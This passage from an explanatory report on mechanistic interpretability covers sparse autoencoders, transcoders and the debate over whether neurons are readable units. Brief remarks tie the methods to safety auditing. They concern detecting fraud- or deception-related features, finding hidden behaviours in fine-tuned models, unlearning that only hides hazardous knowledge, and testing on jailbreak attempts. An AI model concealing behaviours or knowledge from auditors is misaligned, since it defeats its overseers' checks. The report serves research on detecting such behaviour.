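The encoder, on the first line, turns the list of activations x into one coefficient for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, which is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies every entry by its coefficient and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

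L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, S(f) is a penalty for using many entries, such as the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions above and λ is 0.1. For the French program, coefficients of 1 for French and 1 for code reproduce the activations exactly, at a loss of 0.2. Using French alone with a coefficient of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.8, nearly all of it from the error. A fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could reproduce the activations with a single coefficient of 1, at a loss of 0.1. Because of the penalty, adding a separate entry for "French code" therefore lowers the loss, even though the original three entries can already represent the combination.

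A penalty on the sum also makes all the coefficients slightly too small. Many newer versions avoid this with TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. A dictionary usually has many more entries than there are activations in the layer. Leask and colleagues used up to 98,304 entries for a GPT-2 layer with 768 activations per token, and about 40 entries were active at a time.

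A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Its entries therefore represent a step of the computation rather than the activations at one point. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the direct connections between transcoder entries in different layers become linear if the attention patterns are held fixed, which makes it easier to trace how one entry affects another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a network built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few items from a known list of 8,192. Transcoders recovered the list better in every configuration, although a sparse autoencoder could have represented it exactly.

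### Labels and their scores

The entries in a trained dictionary come without labels, and there are tens of thousands of them, so language models write most of the descriptions. McDougall and colleagues show a model some passages that activate an entry and others that don't, and ask it to describe the difference. They then score the description by how accurately a model can use it to tell which passages in a shuffled list activate the entry.

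Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored all the labels in a dictionary of about 32,000 entries this way, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. The label "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates" scored 0.95. So a person who reads the labels can often predict when an entry will be active, but the score doesn't measure whether they could predict what the model does next, which readability requires.

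High scores don't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that dictionaries also get plausible labels when trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for GPT-2. Even random weights preserve some of the patterns in text, so a label can describe the text correctly without describing anything the model uses.

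### The size of a dictionary

Given a dictionary, each activation can be described in few bits. Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 entries for GPT-2, with 64 active at a time. Naming an entry takes 14 bits and its coefficient might take 16, so 64 of them take 1,920 bits, compared with 12,288 bits for the activation's 768 values at 16 bits each. The shorter description is approximate and accounts for 89% of the variation in the activations.

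This dictionary has about 25 million weights, because the encoder and the decoder each need 768 for every entry. Dictionaries of this size for all 12 of GPT-2's layers would have about 300 million weights, while the whole model has about 124 million. The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained has 151 million for a single layer.

Google's suite of dictionaries and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models is a more extreme case. The suite contains over 1 trillion weights, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The five models have about 44 billion in total. Much of the suite consists of alternative versions, so describing one model wouldn't require all of it. But a description of every layer would also have to include the attention patterns and whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. The method fails the test of compactness. A list of labels alone would be far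 shorter than the model, but it couldn't reproduce what the model does.

### What a model loses

To test whether a dictionary is faithful, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They usually report the share of the loss recovered:

recovered = (L_removed − L_dictionary) / (L_removed − L_original)

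Here L_removed is the model's loss when its activations at that layer are replaced by zeros or by their average. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, but 12.0 with zeros and 2.5 with the dictionary. The dictionary then recovers 95% of the loss, even though the rise of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the right token only about 61% of the probability it gave before. The percentage recovered also depends on the baseline. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary in Leask and colleagues' study recovers 91.5% of the loss relative to zeros, but 87.6% relative to averages.

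In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed a more informative scale, based on the computing power needed to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the dictionary inserted. He estimated that this was typically less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of what the original model took. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for a GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million entries. This was a rough extrapolation from scaling curves, and he noted that many papers did not report enough to calculate it. OpenAI's researchers, who introduced the GPT-4 dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), expected that representing such a model faithfully would take a very large number of features.

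Results from 2026 look better on the usual scale, but the dictionaries still degrade predictions substantially. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries for four models with about a billion weights each. On average, these recovered 96.3% of the loss relative to a baseline that uses average activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions with and without the dictionary averaged 0.274, about the same error as treating a fair coin as one that lands heads 82% of the time. These figures are for a dictionary at one layer, and dictionaries at every layer would presumably do more damage. Converting the figures to Bushnaq's scale would require a scaling curve for each model.

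Using more dictionary entries at a time improves the reconstruction but makes the description less compact. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B that recover 98.2% to 99.7% of the loss, but with about 1,000 to 2,000 entries active at a time. The model has only 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so the description is hardly simpler than the activations themselves.

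Another common measure, the share of variance explained, can be badly misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a few huge activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduced only this direction could therefore score 99.9%. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

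Dictionaries sometimes leave out whole features. Leask and colleagues found an entry for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries that had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. On text where that entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. When they copied such missing entries into the smaller dictionary, its reconstructions generally improved. Dictionaries therefore fail the test of completeness too, and Leask and colleagues did not identify a size at which nothing would be missing.

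### Whether two dictionaries agree

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). They found that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the entries of large ones are often not atomic, although some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features.

Feature splitting is a known problem, in which an entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that an entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Splitting would be harmless if it ended at some natural level of detail, but larger dictionaries also combine features, as with the entry for "French code". If objects come in three colours and three shapes,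 a small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each object with one entry instead of two.

To find out how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It approximated each entry as a sum of about four items from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, included items for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of an entry's items, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time. The sums explained only 55% of the variation among the entries, so many entries also contain something that the items miss.

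Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single entry in the other dictionary. By this measure, 30% of entries were shared in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, and 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,000. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these entries had labels that scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.865. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries seem unlikely to make separate runs agree.

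Gerasimov and colleagues got a more favourable result. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. They compared only the decoder directions, and their model and dictionaries were fairly small, which probably explains much of the difference. Removing the recurring entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

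Delisle and Tan seem to have found the opposite. For five models, they ranked entries by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. On average, about 46 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random entries, depending on the model. The cause was again the single dominant direction, which every run reconstructed from a different set of entries. Those entries make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so important entries could still recur slightly more often in general, even though those at the very top of the ranking do not. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models, but still only 44% to 68% of entries across whole dictionaries.

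### Dictionaries made to agree

If several dictionaries describe a model about equally well, researchers can add a rule that selects one. The older penalty on the sum of the coefficients already does this to some extent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, it left only 0.3% of entries unstable but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. They avoided this trade-off by pooling the entries of several runs, keeping those most likely to recur, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It then explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

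Ognev and colleagues built one dictionary for four models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry must represent the same thing in all four. In half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which entries are active, and in the other half one randomly selected model determines this for all four. Each model's coefficients must also reconstruct the activations of the other three. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate ones, and its entries could be labelled about as well. The divergence from the original models' predictions rose from 0.274 with separate dictionaries to 0.330 with the shared one. To add another model, researchers train only a new encoder and decoder and reuse the existing labels.

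This shared dictionary is the closest thing so far to a standard vocabulary for different models, and it fits the evidence that their representations have roughly similar geometry. But training forced the models to share entries, so the result shows only that a common dictionary can be imposed with little loss, not that the models already had one. The same caution applies when repeated training runs on a single model produce similar dictionaries. If every run adds an entry for "French code" because doing so lowers the penalty, the runs will agree even if the model treats French and code as separate features.

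### Features that lie on curves

A more recent explanation for the disagreement is that many features aren't single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that, in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the days of the week lie on a loop, while temperatures, years and colours lie on other curves and surfaces. These shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", its predictions changed smoothly.

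A loop that lies nearly flat takes up only a few dimensions, so a few directions used together could describe every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries instead cover such shapes with many overlapping entries, each responding to a small stretch. Most of the dictionaries they trained had entries for years ending in a particular digit and others for particular decades. There are many ways to divide a curve, so different runs can produce different but equally valid entries. This piecewise coverage would also explain why changing a single entry often fails to steer a model well, since the change pushes the activations off the curve rather than along it.

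Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea on artificial data with 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Entries for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, though the plane itself was fairly consistent across runs. In GPT-2, unstable entries from different runs also covered much the same region of the activation space. Not every unstable entry necessarily arises this way, but the results suggest that a standard form might be possible for groups of entries even where it isn't for single ones.

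Such a form would need a reliable way to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues looked for entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. They recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, and found one they had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method unreliable because many entries respond to parts of several shapes. The groups matter for faithfulness as well as stability. A network that adds numbers by multiplying coordinates on a circle, as the transformers in the last section do, would be hard to understand from separate entries for "about 3" and "about 4", because its formula applies to the whole circle.

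### Uses that don't need a unique dictionary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A useful dictionary is enough for someone who wants to learn something new from a network, because a good idea can come from any dictionary. For example, Bhalla and colleagues mention one that helped identify possible biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data.

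Editing a model is harder. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five entries chosen from the 50 most important, and counted a success only if a control edit left the choice unchanged. With the ordinary ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the entries that rebuild the dominant direction, the success rate rose to 32% in Pythia but stayed below 10% in the other two. In Gemma-2-2B, where that direction is less dominant, the rate was about 64% with or without the exclusion.

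In a safety check, an entry that becomes active when a model writes fraudulent emails is a useful lead that an investigator can test by experiment. But the lack of an entry for deception is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, because training the autoencoder again might produce one. Researchers who want to find the parts the network computes with have therefore also looked elsewhere, including at its neurons and weights.

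## Whether neurons are already the readable units

Researchers stopped treating single neurons as a network's units of meaning because most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, or to nothing recognisable. In a 2023 Anthropic study, a rater gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

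In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata cites both figures and argues that modern networks are far more readable than they suggest. Cammarata started the OpenAI project, helped introduce the idea of superposition, and now works at Goodfire. His working hypothesis is that a network's neurons are its readable parts. If so, premise 4 holds without any dictionary, because the parts that people can name are also the parts that compute.

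### Cammarata's argument

Early interpretability researchers studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, but could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The usual explanation was superposition caused by a shortage of neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons is therefore a poor explanation for why so few were interpretable before.

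He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should be the hardest to read, but he found networks of every size broadly legible. The smaller ones made coarser distinctions. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that layers Cammarata limited to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

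Cammarata then reinterprets the examples that had persuaded the field. The most famous is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, it detects one feature, although a person who looked only at the pictures would list two.

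Another example is a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. In it, a car feature appeared to spread into neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Superposition needs a step like this, because a feature spread over shared neurons is useless unless a later layer can recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog neurons in this way, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description. This removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition but doesn't rule it out in networks that nobody has examined as closely.

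He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the trained neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, even though each step made sense. Under superposition, the grouping would instead be almost arbitrary, so knowing one of a neuron's functions would reveal very little about the others.

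A neuron can be unpredictable even if its history is reasonable. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself". A readable description therefore has to list every offshoot that affects the output, so it gets longer as the neuron acquires more.

### The audit of a language model

Cammarata's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons, like those of most recent language models, take two weighted sums of their inputs instead of one:

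a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers for one token, g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and a is its activation. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones almost to zero, so the first sum works as a gate. If the first sum is 4 and the second is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the second sum is −2, it is about −7.9. If the first sum is −4, the activation stays near zero in both cases. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in either a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata calls these its two poles.

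He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two clean poles.

Cammarata says the percentages also depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It has one job if the threshold is high, but at a lower threshold someone has to decide whether steam engines belong to that job. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Some of the apparent extra jobs were errors by his tool, which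 used only the preceding text and so missed that the Titanic neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". He advises readers to treat any overall score as a rough guide.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

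They first measured how much the weak activations matter. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2.0, it rose by 0.058, so the model would typically give the right token about 94% of the probability it gave before. This shows that weak activations contribute little, but it doesn't show that anyone can read the strong ones. It also doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on another.

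Tigges and colleagues studied what the neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later components use its output. They grouped these connections into modes, or distinct roles in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. But a neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes, so the label "Colorado" would be correct nearly all the time and still fail the test of completeness.

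AI agents then experimented on the neurons and described them in English. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, a judge given only the description "something to do with American states" could probably still tell them from random ones. Even with high accuracy, most of the passages a judge picks out can be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out about 5,000.

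In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron, predicting its activation on each token in text where it fires strongly. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, the simulation would repair about 0.006. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because the rest of the network has to be able to use the simulated activations. However, the 73% figure is for a single neuron. Replacing the whole network with descriptions would require simulating all the neurons together, and errors in one layer would then affect the next.

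The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what drives a neuron, since a wrong description would be unlikely to help. But this test can't reveal a trigger that the description omits, such as tornadoes for the Colorado neuron.

Across the tests, Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range. They accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

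### What neurons contribute to the output

Earlier researchers usually described a neuron by the text that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what it contributes. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the token's list of numbers, so it can push that list only in the direction of w or in the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

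One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it mixes hacking with scripture, but its output adds the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's, because it concerns what neurons add and counts single occasions rather than poles. It also doesn't cover when neurons fire. A reader who knows that a neuron adds "John" still needs to know when it fires to predict what the model will do.

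Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier research had suggested that a model represents a concept differently from one layer to the next, which would require a new vocabulary for each layer. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that a single vocabulary can serve for most of a network.

Their third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So facts can still be read even though they are spread out. This is more encouraging than the memory blocks that Garcia and colleagues built, whose individual weights mean nothing. Editing remains awkward because the neurons involved in one fact are also involved in others. For example, switching off the "John" neuron to change an answer about the Gospel could also affect answers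 about the password cracker.

Other researchers had already found that a small number of neurons can explain particular behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to an output, then traces the circuit responsible. They found that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. This removes much of the advantage of training a dictionary of features, since the main reason to train one is to get a description with few active parts.

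Before the dispute, Chris Potts of Stanford University had argued in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders lose information and that their features are not unique. Neurons avoid both problems, because using them requires no reconstruction and two researchers who study the same network have the same list of neurons.

Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to a model's activations steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in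 its base model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In another case study, most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it.

### How the critics responded

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention and some enthusiastic claims about its importance, but several established researchers were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts regarded it as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of the best models' computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the clock algorithm, found it interesting but did not think it changed the outlook much.

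Potts made his objection before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which weaken it somewhat. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's figures, because Hilton is talking about how much people understand now, and Cammarata about how many neurons have a main job that someone could describe. A person could correctly label every neuron in a model and still know very little about how the neurons work together. Cammarata concedes part of this, having told MIT Technology Review that his news is not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

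*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised a more technical challenge in late November. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, they found the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, this share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many on each token.

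| Model family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the choice of measure. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error. Still, this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, and the absolute number of neurons matters more to a reader. At ten words per neuron, describing what the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would take nearly three million words, which is relevant to premise 5. A narrower question, such as why the model chose one name over another, could be answered with the much smaller circuits that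 Arora and colleagues trace.

inneratom-ai also found that the original measurement was lenient. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, but they left untouched a further expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed about 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small share, so the correction weakens the claim without overturning it.

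Expert neurons may also look clean partly because of the router. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, the neurons there will respond mostly to code, even if other text would also have activated them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the tokens in place of the router. inneratom-ai have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They also plan to test Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but have not yet done so. Their results so far concern how many neurons a model uses, and a model could use many neurons that are all easy to label.

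### Unusual text and weak activations

The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability should help us anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions should be tested on text that is hard to predict. The post suggests gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should be more informative about what the model will do than the prompt alone. The text that the agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues went beyond the neurons' ordinary inputs, but they wrote it to match the descriptions, and a safety inspector needs to know about inputs that don't match.

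Weak activations pose a similar problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons closely associated with one concept respond to others, and that the activations for each concept tend to fall in their own range, with little overlap. A neuron might activate at around 8 for one concept and around 3 for another, so a description based on its strongest activations would miss the second concept. Tigges and colleagues have evidence that weak activations have little effect on the output, but it is an average over many tokens, and an average can stay low even if weak activations matter a great deal in rare cases.

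*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret. This result may be consistent with Cammarata's account, since he attributes messy neurons largely to older architectures, and AlexNet is older than InceptionV1. But it does mean readable neurons are at best a property of well-designed networks.

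### Shared space between the neurons

Even if neurons are readable, superposition may occur elsewhere in a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, partly because the need for compression is much greater there. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all add their output vectors to lists only a few thousand numbers long. A space with a few thousand dimensions has room for only that many directions at right angles to one another, so most of the output vectors must overlap with others.

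Linsefors doubts that the neurons use superposition as well, because having it everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also notes that a method for splitting up the weights found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. One would expect more components if the blocks computed with more features than they have neurons.

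On this view, supporters of neurons and supporters of dictionaries could both be partly right. Neurons would be good units for describing what an MLP block does, but describing the lists that pass between blocks would still require some way to separate overlapping directions. Attention doesn't use neurons of this kind, so it would need its own description. Even an accurate list of neuron labels therefore covers only part of a transformer.

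### A vocabulary that comes with the network

If neurons are the right units, their greatest advantage is faithfulness, because a neuron is by definition part of the network's computation, while a dictionary entry may not correspond to anything the network uses. Researchers can still mislabel a neuron, but they can check the label by changing the neuron itself.

How much space a description saves depends on how exact it has to be. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 20,000 weights for each neuron, which take about 325,000 bits at 16 bits each. A description of 20 words takes about 1,000 bits. But the words don't specify how strongly the neuron fires or exactly what it adds, so nobody could run the network from them. Adding the missing numbers would mean including most of the weights, unless someone found a shorter way to write those numbers.

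Neurons do not provide the standard form that premise 3 requires, because separately trained networks arrange them differently. Shone and Dunlap could compare models neuron by neuron only because one was a fine-tuned version of the other. For other networks, researchers would have to match the neurons first, and the reordering methods used in model merging fully match them only in some cases.

Matching neurons by their descriptions instead of their weights might work better, but Cammarata's results suggest that it would often fail to pair them. If a small network has one neuron for cars and a large one has twenty, no single neuron among the twenty corresponds to the small network's one. Two networks of the same size could also divide the same knowledge differently. One could attach "do it yourself" to a neuron for "diy", and the other to a neuron for home repairs. Each network would then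 be readable in its own vocabulary, but comparing them would still require translating between the two.

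## Dividing the weights themselves into simple components

Neurons and dictionary entries both describe a network's activations. A person could know what every activation represents and still not know how the weights produce it. In the networks that learned modular addition, for example, one can't tell from the circles alone whether a network uses the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm. Since 2025, a group of researchers at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire has tried to divide the weights into simple parts instead. If this works, premise 4 holds in a strong sense, because the named parts add up to the network itself.

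Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that even if the fact involves many neurons in several layers, a single list of numbers, one for each weight in the network, holds it. When the network uses the fact, changing the weights in proportion to the numbers in this list changes the output. On all other inputs, subtracting the list from the weights should leave the output unchanged.

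A transcoder also describes a step of the computation, but with a wider network of a different kind. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a replacement can compute things the original could not, so it may reach the same outputs in a different way. Pieces of the original weights avoid this problem, because any combination of them is a set of weights the same network could have had.

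### One matrix in two pieces

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. The method, called parameter decomposition, writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. So v is what the piece reads and u is what it writes. A matrix with four weights can be the sum of two such pieces:

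```
3  1     2  2      1 -1
1  3  =  2  2  +  -1  1
```

The first piece responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. For the input (1, 1), the matrix gives (4, 4), all of it from the first piece. For the input (1, −1), it gives (2, −2), all of it from the second. If the network receives only these two kinds of input, each piece handles one kind, although each of the four original weights combines contributions from both pieces.

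There are endlessly many other ways to split the same matrix. Its two columns also add up to it, for example, but the network would need both columns for both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues use four demands to choose between the possible splits:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
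- Each piece is as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole network could count as one piece.

Suppose we add two more pieces to the example, one with a 5 in the top left corner and one with a −5. They cancel, so the total is still correct, and removing both changes nothing. But removing only the −5 changes the output for (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (9, 4). Both pieces therefore count as needed under the third demand, which makes this split worse than the original.

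Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more serious way to cheat. Someone could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data, each giving the right output only for its own text, and add one leftover piece to make the pieces add up to the network's weights. Keeping only the matching piece would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly, but the pieces would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. The third demand rules this out, because switching on the pieces for other texts would ruin the output. It also lets people combine explanations, since the pieces that explain the output on one text and those that explain it on another should still work for both texts when used together.

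### From toy networks to a language model

In the first version, by Braun and colleagues, each component was a complete set of weights for the network, so a hundred components took as much memory as a hundred networks. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components would be active at a time. The method also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which are often inaccurate for this purpose. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks.

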